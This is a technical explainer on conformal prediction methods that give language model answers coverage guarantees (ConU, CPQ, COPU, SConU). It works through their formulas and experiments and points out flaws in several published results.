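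A simpler repair keeps the failed questions in the calibration set. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives them an infinite score, as SCOPE-Gen does. The guarantee then applies to all questions. With 1,000 calibration questions, 200 failures and α = 0.25, the threshold is the 751st smallest score, which is finite because 800 questions have finite scores. At α = 0.1, the threshold would be the 901st smallest score, which is infinite, so every set would contain all ten samples and still cover only about 80% of questions.

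Li and colleagues tested a closely related repair that counts a failed question as a miss at every threshold. They used five open models and six question-answering datasets, with 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short of its target when α was below the share of failed questions, and met the target once α was above it.

### Results on seven models

Wang and colleagues tested ConU at α = 0.1 on TriviaQA, CoQA and two medical benchmarks, MedMCQA and MedQA, the latter drawn from professional board exams. They treated the medical questions as free-text tasks rather than multiple choice, and used one calibration question for every ten test questions. Each table cell gives coverage, then average set size.

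| Model | TriviaQA | CoQA | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 91.0%, 2.28 | 93.4%, 2.26 | 100%, 4.28 | 91.3%, 3.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.8%, 2.24 | 91.9%, 2.49 | 90.7%, 4.20 | 90.4%, 3.26 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 94.3%, 2.34 | 90.7%, 2.45 | 90.5%, 2.68 | 93.2%, 2.60 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 91.7%, 2.19 | 91.6%, 2.28 | 91.7%, 3.40 | 92.5%, 2.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.2%, 2.26 | 92.7%, 2.47 | 90.3%, 3.29 | 92.1%, 2.98 |
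| LLaMA-3-70B | 92.2%, 1.03 | 91.0%, 1.71 | 93.7%, 2.15 | 92.5%, 1.60 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.1%, 1.96 | 91.7%, 2.13 | 91.8%, 2.49 | 90.4%, 2.02 |

The strongest open model, LLaMA-3-70B, has the smallest sets on every benchmark, and most models need larger sets for the medical questions. Wang and colleagues conclude from the average set size of 1.03 on TriviaQA that the sets almost identify the correct answer, but this applies only to questions for which the model had sampled a correct answer.

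The test questions were almost certainly selected in the same way as the calibration questions. Coverage cannot exceed the share of questions with a correct sample, so 100% coverage on MedQA means that LLaMA-2-7B sampled a correct answer to every test question. This is hard to believe for an unselected set of questions, because the model's most likely answer was right only 38% of the time in the paper's accuracy test. The table therefore shows coverage given successful sampling. Converting this into overall coverage requires h, which the paper does not report.

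It is also surprising that all 28 results are above 90%, since nearly half of all calibration sets normally fall short of the target. Part of the excess probably comes from how ConU scores the calibration questions. A set needs only one correct answer, so the relevant score is the lowest among the correct samples. ConU instead uses the score of the correct sample closest to the reference, which may be higher.

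For example, the model might give one correct wording in six samples and another, closer to the reference, in only one. If the two wordings fall into different groups, ConU records the high uncertainty of the rarer one. This raises the threshold, so other questions get larger sets than they need. Wang, Kuang and colleagues avoid this in *Beyond Surface Statistics* by using the best-scoring correct answer.

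Coverage also met its target in every test at α = 0.05 and α = 0.01. These results are less informative about ConU because the paper gives no set sizes for them. The TriviaQA tests used at most 273 calibration questions, so the threshold at α = 0.01 was the largest or second-largest calibration score. Such a loose threshold may keep most of the ten samples.

### Empty sets and choosing a single answer

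A set is empty when every sample scores above the threshold. For example, if ten samples split evenly into five groups, with a similarity of 0.3 between any two groups, each answer scores 0.86, so a threshold of 0.75 excludes them all.

If a question has a correct sample, an empty set is always a miss, because the filter has removed that sample. The share of empty sets therefore cannot exceed the miss rate. For LLaMA-3-70B on TriviaQA, this share is at most 7.8%, and the average set size of 1.03 may reflect a mix of empty sets and sets with two or more answers. If a question has no correct sample, an empty set does not reduce coverage and may be the most useful result, since the user can see from it that the model is unsure. Wang and colleagues suggest passing such questions to experts.

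If c is the coverage over all test questions and e is the share of empty sets, coverage among the non-empty sets is c/(1−e). With 90% coverage and 8% empty sets, this is 97.8%. Wang and colleagues found that coverage among non-empty sets rose to 100% for LLaMA-2-7B as they increased α, and argue that users can therefore be assured that a non-empty set contains the correct answer.

The way they selected test questions nearly guaranteed their result. A higher α lowers the threshold, until only questions with nearly unanimous samples still have non-empty sets. Each selected question has at least one correct sample, so if all ten samples agree, a set that keeps them must contain a correct answer. In real use, a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, which gives a non-empty set with no correct answer, but the selected questions exclude such cases.

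Wang and colleagues also picked the answer with the lowest uncertainty from each set. They compared it with the answer from beam search, which looks for the text the model considers most likely. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. The smallest gain was 0.4 percentage points, for Vicuna-13B on TriviaQA (78.4% to 78.8%), and the largest was 5.25 points, for Mistral-7B on MedQA (38.65% to 43.9%).

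These gains must come from the uncertainty score, not the conformal threshold. When a set is non-empty, its lowest-uncertainty answer is also the lowest-uncertainty answer among all ten samples, so the threshold doesn't change the choice. When a set is empty, the threshold leaves no answer to choose. The score favours the most common meaning, so it works much like a majority vote. Comparing it with a majority vote over the same ten samples would show whether it does any better.

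### Judging the uncertainty measure separately from the sets

Wang and colleagues also use the name ConU for a measure of the model's uncertainty about a whole question, which is the score U of an answer from the largest group. In the *Frankenstein* example, it is 0.565. This measure needs no calibration set and comes with no guarantee.

They tested how well it predicts whether the model's most likely answer is correct, using five samples per question. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared it with eight other measures on five models. These measures included the degree matrix, which uses only text to measure how similar the samples are to one another, and semantic entropy, which uses token probabilities to measure the spread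 over meanings. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Benchmark | ConU | Degree matrix | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.769 |
| CoQA | 0.753 | 0.755 | 0.720 |
| MedQA | 0.652 | 0.644 | 0.555 |
| MedMCQA | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.558 |

ConU had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, though its lead over the degree matrix was usually small. On CoQA, the degree matrix was slightly better on average. ConU's measure also works with few samples, reaching an AUROC of 0.808 with four samples from LLaMA-3-8B on TriviaQA.

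On MedQA, the sets covered at least 90% of the selected questions with every model, even though the uncertainty measure is only moderately better than guessing. A random score would have reached that coverage too, so high coverage does not show that the measure is good.

A high AUROC doesn't establish coverage either. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it would stay the same even if the user picked a threshold that was far too strict. It is also computed from only one answer per question. A measure could perfectly separate questions whose most likely answer is right from the rest and still not help find a less common correct answer among the samples. Sets with several answers are useful mainly when the correct answer is one of these less common ones.

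Two experiments from 2026 varied the score while keeping the calibration procedure fixed. When Li and colleagues removed parts of their score, coverage remained broadly stable, but the average set size changed noticeably. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a score that combines answer frequency with how much the question changes the model's predictions at each layer. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, both scores met the permitted miss rate of 30%, but the layer-based score produced smaller sets, averaging 1.98 answers compared with 2.46. Its miss rate was also lower, at 19.2% compared with 22.9%. The layer-based score requires access to the model's internal layers, so users who receive only text cannot use it.

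## When the correct answer was never sampled: the CPQ method

No threshold can select an answer that the model never produced. ConU's guarantee excludes questions whose correct answer was never sampled, while SCOPE-Gen keeps them in the calibration set with an infinite score. Keeping them makes the guarantee apply to all questions, but it also imposes a minimum on the miscoverage level α that a user can choose. Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ) removes this minimum by adding to some sets a label that represents every answer the model did not produce.

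### The lowest reachable miscoverage level

Suppose sampling fails on m of the n calibration questions. Those m questions have infinite scores, which leaves n−m finite ones. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so it is finite only if that rank is at most n−m. Solving for α gives

α ≥ (m+1)/(n+1).

With 19 calibration questions and two failures, the lowest achievable α is 3/20, or 15%. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, but only 17 scores are finite. Conformal risk control has the same limit. Even its most cautious setting, which keeps every sampled answer, misses m times, so the method requires (m+1)/(n+1) ≤ α.

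In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues give a lower value, NL/(N+1), where N is the number of calibration questions and L is the share on which sampling failed. In the notation above, this is m/(n+1), or 10% in the example. They state that a user can control any α at or above this value, but in the example the threshold is infinite at α = 0.1.

The two formulas differ in whether they count the new question as a failure. The failure rate over all n+1 questions is m/(n+1) if sampling succeeds on the new question and (m+1)/(n+1) if it fails. An α below m/(n+1) is out of reach in both cases, so SConU's condition is necessary. The condition from conformal risk control is sufficient for a finite threshold because it allows for the worse case. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) requires 1−α to be below the share of calibration questions with a correct sample, which puts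 its limit between the other two. The choice hardly matters for large calibration sets. With 200 failures in 1,000 questions, the limits are 19.98% for SConU, 20.00% for the 2026 paper and 20.08% for conformal risk control.

Even a finite threshold doesn't prove that the target coverage is achievable. The theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires the most cautious setting to keep the loss on every question within α, but a question on which sampling fails has a loss of 1. The marginal guarantee survives only if an infinite threshold counts as a success, as though the set contained every possible text. Suppose sampling fails on 15% of all questions and α is 0.1. Coverage could not exceed 85%, yet about one in five calibration sets of 19 questions would contain at most one failure and so give a finite threshold. With 1,000 calibration questions, fewer than one set in 100,000 would give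 a finite threshold. SAFER's upper bound on the failure rate guards against the same error.

### A label for everything else

Below the lowest reachable level, some sets would have to include the whole output space. Nobody can list that space, so Noorani and colleagues use a single label, "everything else", for the part of it that the model didn't produce. For the *Frankenstein* question, a set containing "Percy Shelley", "Lord Byron" and "everything else" would count as covering "Mary Shelley". The "query oracle" in the method's name is their term for a model that returns one sampled answer per request.

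A set containing all the sampled answers and the label "everything else" always covers the correct answer, even when sampling missed it. A similar problem arises in classification when a new item may belong to a class that is absent from the data. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) handles this with a statistical test of whether the item belongs to an unseen class.

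Putting the label on every set would give 100% coverage, so the aim is to use the label as rarely as possible within a fixed average number of samples per question. CPQ must decide how many samples each question gets and which sets need the label. It bases both decisions on the missing mass, the probability that the answer to a question is still unseen after t samples.

### The Good–Turing estimate

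The missing mass concerns answers that nobody has seen, but the answers that appeared exactly once give an estimate of it. Let N₁ be their number. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is

missing mass ≈ N₁/t.

Suppose ten samples for the *Frankenstein* question are "Mary Shelley" five times, "Percy Shelley" and "Bram Stoker" twice each, and "Lord Byron" once. Only "Lord Byron" appears once, so the estimate is 1/10. If the samples had split 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, five answers would appear once and the estimate would be 5/10.

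This works because any one of the t samples can be treated as a new draw made after the other t−1. Its answer is new if it appears in none of the others, which is true for exactly N₁ of the t samples. N₁/t is therefore an unbiased estimate of the missing mass after t−1 samples. Another sample cannot increase the missing mass, so N₁/t is slightly too high as an estimate for t samples, by at most 1/t on average.

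The estimate is very noisy when the number of samples, t, is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known result that the error is at most 1/t + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/t) with probability at least 1−γ. At ten samples and 95% confidence, this bound is 1.7, which is uninformative because the estimated quantity lies between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 2,600 samples. The typical error is smaller than this worst case, but Noorani and colleagues also name very small sampling budgets as a limitation.

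Answers must be grouped by meaning, because ten correct answers in ten different wordings would otherwise give a missing mass of 1. Noorani and colleagues use LLaMA-3-8B to check whether two answers match, which requires that one implies the other and that the reverse direction is at least neutral. An answer with extra detail can therefore be grouped with a shorter version. They also compared four ways of grouping on TriviaQA, and at 80% coverage the share of sets with the label stayed between 42% and 44%.

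### When to stop sampling

Another sample is worth paying for if it is likely to reduce the missing mass. If the model gives answer j with probability pⱼ, the expected missing mass after t samples is Σ pⱼ(1−pⱼ)ᵗ, and one more sample lowers it by Σ pⱼ²(1−pⱼ)ᵗ. That sum is also 2/((t+2)(t+1)) times the expected number of answers that appear exactly twice in t+2 samples. Noorani and colleagues simplify this to

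expected fall ≈ 2N₂/t²,

where N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice so far. In the example with counts of 5, 2, 2 and 1, it is 2 × 2/100, so an eleventh sample should lower the missing mass by about four percentage points. On two artificial distributions with 100 possible answers, this estimate followed the true fall closely and varied much less than the difference between successive Good–Turing estimates.

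The first principle of CPQ is to keep sampling until the expected fall in missing mass from one more sample drops below a cut-off. The cut-off is the same for all questions, and the user tunes it on a separate part of the calibration data so that the average number of samples meets the budget. A shared cut-off makes sense because if one more sample would reduce the missing mass more on question A than the last sample did on question B, moving a sample from B to A lowers the average missing mass without increasing the total number of samples.

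The pseudocode doesn't quite implement this principle. Noorani and colleagues write the change in missing mass as a negative number, −2N₂/t², and stop once it is at or below a negative cut-off. Taken literally, this rule stops when the expected fall is large, which contradicts their theorem and their explanation. Presumably they meant to stop when 2N₂/t² drops to a small positive number.

The corrected rule would stop after one sample, because no answer can have appeared twice by then and N₂ is 0. Neither the preprint nor the version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings states a minimum number of samples that would prevent this. The literal rule can't stop before some answer has appeared twice, but it has other problems. With a cut-off of 0.02, sampling ends after two samples if they match, while a question whose first repeat comes after the tenth sample may never reach the cut-off.

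A user can fix the rule by setting a minimum number of samples to draw before applying it and a maximum overall, as long as both are the same for calibration and new questions. Even then, a minimum of five samples may be too few. If 20 answers are equally likely, a sixth sample would lower the missing mass by 3.9 percentage points on average, but in 58% of cases the first five samples all differ and the estimated drop is zero.

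### Which answers enter the set

The second principle is a nonconformity score under which the "everything else" label enters the prediction set last. A sampled answer scores one minus its estimated probability, and the label scores two minus the estimated missing mass. Sampled answers therefore score between 0 and 1, and the label between 1 and 2. If the correct answer to a calibration question was never sampled, the question gets the label's finite score instead of an infinite one. The threshold is the usual one from split conformal prediction.

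Noorani and colleagues give another Good–Turing formula for the probabilities of sampled answers. An answer that appeared r times gets (r+1)Nᵣ₊₁/(tNᵣ), where Nᵣ is the number of answers that appeared r times. With few samples, this can give a more frequent answer a lower probability than a less frequent one. In the example, no answer appeared six times, so "Mary Shelley", with five appearances, gets a probability of zero, while "Lord Byron" gets 0.4. The experiments avoid this by scaling the answers' frequencies so that they and the missing mass sum to 1. With a missing mass of 0.1, multiplying each frequency by 0.9 gives "Mary Shelley" a probability of 0.45 and a score of 0.55. "Lord Byron" then scores 0.91 and the label 1.9.

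Suppose sampling failed on 200 of 1,000 calibration questions and α is 0.1. The threshold is the 901st smallest score. The 800 successful questions all score below 1, so the threshold is the 101st smallest score among the failures. If that score is 1.7, every set with an estimated missing mass of at least 0.3 gets the label. That includes the set for the question with counts of 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, but not the set for the one with counts of 5, 2, 2 and 1.

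A threshold above 1 also admits every sampled answer to every question, so CPQ filters out no sampled answers whenever it needs the label. If α is at or above the lowest reachable level, the threshold falls among the sampled answers' scores, and CPQ works like an ordinary frequency method, without the label.

If sampling fails on a share f of questions, at least f−α of all sets must include the label, which is 10% in this example. CPQ would achieve this minimum only if it identified exactly which questions had failed. The missing mass is an imperfect guide because it depends on the model's answers, not on whether they are correct. If all ten samples are "Percy Shelley" and the correct answer is someone else, the estimated missing mass is zero and the label gets the worst possible score of 2. Once 100 of the 1,000 calibration questions fail in this way, the threshold rises to 2 and the label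 enters every set. CPQ therefore remains valid at low α, but it becomes uninformative when the model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample on more than about a share α of questions.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* also points out that the unseen mass may not be enough to tell whether the correct answer to a particular question is missing from the samples. Its method predicts from the question alone, before any sampling, whether the model will produce a correct answer, and filters out questions where it predicts failure. If sampling still fails on a share ρ of the questions that pass the filter, coverage among the questions that pass lies between 1−α−ρ and 1−ρ. Average coverage was 74% for questions that passed and 65% for all questions, so the filter helped but let many sampling failures through.

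### What the proofs assume

CPQ's coverage guarantee requires only that the questions are exchangeable and that calibration and new questions use the same sampling procedure. The correct answer's score is one minus its estimated probability if the model produced it, and the label's score otherwise. These scores are exchangeable across questions, so the usual rank argument gives coverage of at least 1−α. This holds even if the estimates of missing mass are wrong and the stopping rule is poor. The guarantee is marginal, and every set that contains the label counts as covered.

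Both optimality results need a much stronger assumption, that the model draws its answers from the same distribution as the true answers. Under that assumption, each answer adds its probability to the coverage at a penalty of one unit of set size, while the label adds the missing mass at a much larger penalty. The best sets are built by adding whatever gives the most coverage per unit of penalty, so the label comes last.

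For a question with a single correct answer, however, a model that matched the truth would always answer correctly, leaving no uncertainty to measure. The results fit questions whose answers vary, such as which word a random speaker will say next. For trivia or arithmetic, they motivate the method but don't show that it is the best. Noorani and colleagues also optimise the number of samples separately from the sets, and note that this only approximates the joint optimum.

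### Tests against Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen

Noorani and colleagues used three benchmarks and marked answers by exact match. In Geometric Shapes, LLaMA-3-8B had to name a shape from the text commands that draw it, and in Date Understanding it had to work out dates. Mixtral-8x7B answered the GSM8K arithmetic questions. Neither baseline has an "everything else" label, so they added one to both. They also tuned CPQ to use the same average number of samples as the baselines.

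The last column of the table is the coverage minus the share of sets with the label. This is the share of all questions for which the user got a correct answer in a set without the label.

| Benchmark and target | Method | Coverage | Sets with "everything else" | Correct answer, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Shapes, 60% | Conformal Language Modeling | 58% | 40% | 18% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 30% |
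| | CPQ | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| GSM8K, 95% | Conformal Language Modeling | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 32% |
| | CPQ | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| Date Understanding, 70% | Conformal Language Modeling | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| | CPQ | 71% | 25% | 46% |

These gains are large but depend on the target. At 90% on GSM8K, CPQ never used the label, and SCOPE-Gen used it in only 10% of sets. At 90% on Geometric Shapes, CPQ used it in 76% of sets, almost the same as the 77% for Conformal Language Modeling. On Date Understanding, CPQ used it in 72% of sets and Conformal Language Modeling in 63%, although Conformal Language Modeling reached only 84% coverage.

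The datasets are also small. GSM8K had 300 questions and the other two benchmarks had 250 each, with half of the questions used for calibration. The results are averages over 50 random splits of the same questions, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would do on a new sample. Even across these splits, CPQ's 16% on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 14 points, and SCOPE-Gen's 61% had a standard deviation of 26 points.

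The added label makes the comparison harder to interpret. Conformal Language Modeling has a high-probability guarantee, so its average coverage should normally be above the target. In these tests, its coverage was below the target in 13 of 15 settings, including 42% against a target of 50% on Geometric Shapes. It also put the label on 48% of its GSM8K sets at a target of 80%, while SCOPE-Gen put it on none. The adapted version therefore seems neither calibrated nor efficient, and the results may understate how well the original method could perform with a better rule for the label.

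Comparisons between versions of CPQ avoid this problem. On SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to make GPT models hallucinate, the baseline version used a fixed number of GPT-4o samples per question and a simpler calibration rule. At a target of 60%, adaptive sampling cut the share of sets with the label from 16% to 11%, and CPQ's score cut it further to 4%. The average number of sampled answers per set rose from 0.85 to 3.47. At 80%, the shares were 48%, 41% and 40%, so CPQ's score made almost no difference. On the three main benchmarks, adaptive sampling helped most when the budget was small.

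### COPU: adding the true answer to the candidates

COPU avoids infinite scores by adding the reference answer to the candidates. Wang and colleagues score each candidate by feeding it back into the model with the question, multiplying its token probabilities, and applying a softmax to the products. The nonconformity score is one minus the result. With only five samples per question and a target of 90%, coverage ranged from 87% to 97% across six open models and four datasets.

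In real use, the reference answer to a new question isn't available to add to the candidates. Its absence also changes the other candidates' scores, because the softmax makes each score depend on which candidates are present. Suppose all five samples are "Percy Shelley", with a probability of 0.6, and the reference, "Mary Shelley", has a probability of 0.2. During calibration, both are candidates, and "Mary Shelley" scores 0.60. For a new question with the same samples, "Percy Shelley" is the only candidate. It scores 0 whatever its probability, so the set contains only that answer.

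Part of the idea can still work. Anyone with access to token probabilities can score the reference answers to the calibration questions without sampling or a softmax, as in classical conformal prediction. This gives a minimum probability c, and with probability at least 1−α the reference answer to a new question has a probability of at least c. Sampling t answers at the same settings then misses it with probability at most (1−c)ᵗ, so

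coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1−c)ᵗ.

With c = 0.05, limiting sampling to 60 answers lowers coverage by at most 4.6 percentage points. With c = 0.001, keeping the loss that small takes about 3,100 samples. If the model gives many reference answers a negligible probability, the method therefore needs more samples than are affordable. CPQ needs no token probabilities and works with any sampling budget, but some of its sets include the label.

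### Is "everything else" more than a refusal?

A set that includes the "everything else" label rules nothing out, because a threshold high enough to admit the label also admits every sampled answer. Discarding all such sets would turn CPQ into a method that declines some questions and makes the same errors on the rest. On GSM8K, CPQ misses the correct answer on 5% of questions. These misses all fall among the 84% of sets without the label, so the error rate among those sets is about 6%.

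As with Generative Prediction Sets, the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among answered questions to α, because uninformative sets count as successes. Kotte shows that holding this rate to α requires declining at least (μ−α)/(1−α) of all questions, where μ is the error rate without declining. If sampling fails on 20% of questions and α is 0.1, the minimum is 11.1%, slightly more than the 10% of labels that CPQ's weaker guarantee requires.

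The label still has a practical advantage over rejecting a whole task. When α is too low, SAFER returns no sets for any question, but CPQ can return ordinary sets for questions where the model's answers agree. The labelled sets can also be useful to someone who can check them. For example, a librarian who receives "Percy Shelley, Lord Byron or someone else" can look up both names and knows that the answer may be neither.

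That benefit depends on keeping the sampled answers next to the "everything else" label. Noorani and colleagues explain in their preprint that CPQ removes other answers once the label is in a set, since they add no coverage. The SimpleQA results fit this explanation. The average number of sampled answers fell from 3.47 to 1.70 when the coverage target rose from 60% to 80%, whereas under the published score a higher threshold could only have added answers. If the set contains only "everything else", the user learns only that the model has no reliable answer, which is the same as a refusal.

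## Declining unusual questions before building a set: SConU

CPQ and the methods before it assume that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. SConU, short for selective conformal uncertainty, tries to detect questions that break this assumption. It checks whether the model is unusually uncertain about a new question compared with the calibration questions. If so, it declines to answer; otherwise, it builds an ordinary conformal set.

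### The two p-values

In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty u about a multiple-choice question by the entropy −Σ P ln P, summed over the probabilities P of the options. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. If the model returns only text, the frequencies of the sampled answers replace the probabilities. The conformal p-value of a new question is

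p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uᵢ ≥ u)/(n+1).

SConU computes p, the share of all n+1 questions, including the new one, that are at least as uncertain as the new one. It declines the new question if p is at or below a significance level τ, which Wang and colleagues set equal to α. If the new question is exchangeable with the others, SConU declines it with probability at most τ, by the usual rank argument.

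A second version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if the method would have handled it correctly. It builds a set for each calibration question, using a threshold from the others, and checks whether the set contains the correct answer:

p′ = (1 + number of calibration questions with uᵢ ≥ u whose own set contains the correct answer)/(n+1).

The idea is that if the set for a very uncertain calibration question misses the correct answer, that question is poor evidence that the method can handle such questions.

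Suppose there are 19 calibration questions, α and τ are both 0.2, and the new question has an entropy of 1.28. If five calibration questions have an entropy at least that high, p = (1+5)/20 = 0.30 and SConU answers. If the sets for only two of those five contain the correct answer, p′ = (1+2)/20 = 0.15 and SConU-Pro declines.

Because p′ never exceeds p, SConU-Pro declines every question that SConU declines, and often more. It can decline exchangeable questions with probability above τ, contrary to an argument in Wang and colleagues' appendix. For example, suppose α and τ are both 0.1 and the misses all fall on the most uncertain tenth of the calibration questions. Those questions then add nothing to the count, so SConU-Pro declines roughly the most uncertain fifth of new questions. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) proves a weaker bound for p-values of this form. Applied to SConU-Pro,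 it means that for at most about a share τ of all questions, the method declines when the set would have contained the correct answer.

Both tests react only to high uncertainty. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in every sample, the entropy is 0, p is 1 and SConU always answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same uncertainty even when the model gets one right and the other wrong. SConU-Pro can discount such cases among the calibration questions, but it can't detect them among new questions.

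A p-value for one question is also weak evidence about whether a whole batch of questions has changed. The p-values of many questions could be combined into a single test, but they all depend on the same calibration set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions, remains valid. Wang and colleagues suggest using that procedure to combine several uncertainty measures for one question, but the 2021 result concerns several questions under one measure. Dividing τ by the number of measures would be a safe alternative.

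### How much of the improvement comes from declining?

One experiment uses LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro with a permitted miss rate of 28%, just above the lowest reachable level for every subject. With Psychology questions as the calibration set, the miss rate on Math questions was 83% before SConU's filter and 15% after it.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions the filter declined, but the two miss rates give a minimum. Before filtering, 17% of the Math sets contained the correct answer, and after filtering, 85% of the remaining ones did. The filter doesn't change the sets for the questions it keeps, so the kept sets that contain the correct answer can make up at most 17% of all the original sets. If k is the share of questions kept, 0.85k is at most 0.17, so k is at most 20%. SConU therefore declined at least four in five Math questions, assuming that both results use the same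 scores. The true number could be much higher, because the miss rate would also be 15% if the filter kept only 20 questions and three of their sets lacked the correct answer.

The same calculation applies to a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, with Biology as the calibration set and Chemistry as the test set. Its miss rate was 56% when the permitted rate was 20%, and Wang and colleagues report that SConU brought it within the limit. Meeting the limit requires declining at least 45% of the Chemistry questions, since at most 0.44/0.80 = 55% can be kept.

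Some of the declined questions already had empty sets. With Psychology or Biology as the calibration set, the average set size in many other subjects was below one before filtering. An empty set counts as a miss, although the user learns much the same from it as from a refusal. Some of the fall in the miss rate therefore comes only from counting these questions differently.

With SConU-Pro, every remaining question in these tests had a set of exactly one answer, and most of the miss rates were zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method accurately identifies the correct answer to each question. But we would expect the same results from a filter that keeps only the easiest questions. A useful baseline would be to select the same number of questions by lowest entropy and let the model give its single best answer to each.

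Setting τ = α also makes SConU decline many questions that come from the same distribution as the calibration set. At a level of 28%, SConU would decline about 28% of new Psychology questions even when calibrated on Psychology, and SConU-Pro could decline up to about 56%.

### Does coverage fail within one subject?

Wang and colleagues also report "significant coverage anomalies" when the calibration and test questions come from the same subject. For example, Qwen-2-7B's miss rate on Health questions at α = 0.1 averaged 10.19% over 100 random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.85 percentage points.

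There were 500 Health questions, and each split put half of them in the calibration set. The reported medians are all multiples of 1/250, which confirms that the test sets had 250 questions. A random split guarantees exchangeability, so the expected results can be calculated. With 250 calibration questions, the threshold's true miss rate averages 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 1.89 points. Measuring it on only 250 test questions adds another 1.89 points of noise, so the total is

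√(1.89² + 1.89²) = 2.67 points.

The observed average is 0.23 points above the expected one, which is less than its standard error of 0.27. The observed spread of 2.85 is also within the normal range for 100 splits, so neither figure is anomalous. Even when everything works as it should, the miss rate in any one split has a better than 40% chance of exceeding 10%.

The same holds for more models and levels. For two models, two subjects and nine values of α, nine of the 36 average miss rates exceeded their targets before filtering, while chance alone would produce about 11.

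SConU's filter seems to have declined very few questions in these tests, which doesn't fit the stated significance level. With τ = α, it should decline about 25 of the 250 test questions at α = 0.1 and about 225 at α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, a set contains an answer only if the model is extremely confident in it, so keeping just the most confident tenth of questions should greatly reduce the miss rate. For Qwen-2-7B on Health, the miss rate fell only from 87.9% to 87.5%. All 36 medians after filtering are also still multiples of 1/250, as if every question had stayed in the test set. The small improvements in the table are therefore weak evidence about how SConU performs at τ = α.

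### Filtering only the new questions

SConU's filter removes the most uncertain new questions but leaves the most uncertain calibration questions in place. The remaining new questions therefore no longer match the calibration set, even if all the questions were exchangeable at the start. The argument for SConU treats the two groups as exchangeable once the outliers are removed, so it doesn't establish that the usual guarantee applies.

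Suppose 1,000 new questions are exchangeable with the calibration set and α = τ = 0.1. About 100 sets miss, and the filter declines about 100 questions. If 30 of the misses are among the declined questions, the miss rate on the rest is 70/900 = 7.8%. If only two are, it is 98/900 = 10.9%. In the worst case, none are, and the rate is α/(1−τ) = 11.1%. At the 28% level of the Psychology experiment, the same formula gives 0.28/0.72 = 38.9%.

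The result is therefore conservative when the sets for declined questions would have missed the correct answer more often than average, which depends on the nonconformity score. When the score is one minus the option's probability, sets tend to miss more often on hard questions, so declining the uncertain ones should lower the miss rate. Adaptive prediction sets are larger for uncertain questions, so the misses may be concentrated on questions where the model is confident, and declining the uncertain ones could raise the miss rate.

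Jin and Ren found this kind of reversal when they predicted whether chemical compounds would bind to a target, using a dataset of 41,127 compounds. Among those with the lowest predicted binding, ordinary conformal sets missed the true label too often with the adaptive score and too rarely with a simpler one. The pattern was reversed among those with the highest predicted binding. They also cite an earlier analysis of drug data in which more than 30% of the sets that predicted only "active" were wrong, although the permitted miss rate was 1%.

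The remedy is to apply the same selection to the calibration questions. Jin and Ren keep a calibration question only if it would also have passed the filter had it traded places with the new question. Given that the new question was selected, it is exchangeable with the calibration questions kept in this way. Their scores then give a threshold with

P(the set contains the correct answer, given that the method answers) ≥ 1−α.

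In the example with 19 calibration questions and τ = 0.2, SConU answers only if at least four of them are as uncertain as the new question. The corrected method drops the four most uncertain calibration questions and sets its threshold to the score at rank ⌈16 × 0.8⌉ = 13 among the remaining 15, instead of rank 16 among all 19. This requires no extra labels or model calls.

A related theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* covers any selection rule that ignores the order of the questions. SConU-Pro's filter uses the correct answers to the calibration questions, so the matching group can depend on the candidate answer being tested. That makes the calculation harder. A simpler option is to choose an entropy cut-off on separate data and calibrate only on questions below it. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, also select confident cases first and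 then calibrate on them.

This correction restores the guarantee for exchangeable questions, but it can't make Psychology questions valid calibration data for Math. They would be valid only if the scores of correct answers also had the same distribution in both subjects after the uncertain questions are removed. This condition fails if the model is confidently wrong more often in Math, and the filter can't detect that.

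### Recalibrating for a different mix of questions

Instead of declining the unfamiliar questions, a user can adjust the threshold to suit them. Weighted conformal prediction does this by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Let w(x) be the ratio of how common question x is in the new setting to how common it is in the calibration set. Calibration question i then counts for

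w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new question. The threshold is the smallest score at which these shares add up to at least 1−α. The new question's own share sits at infinity, like the extra 1 in the rank formula.

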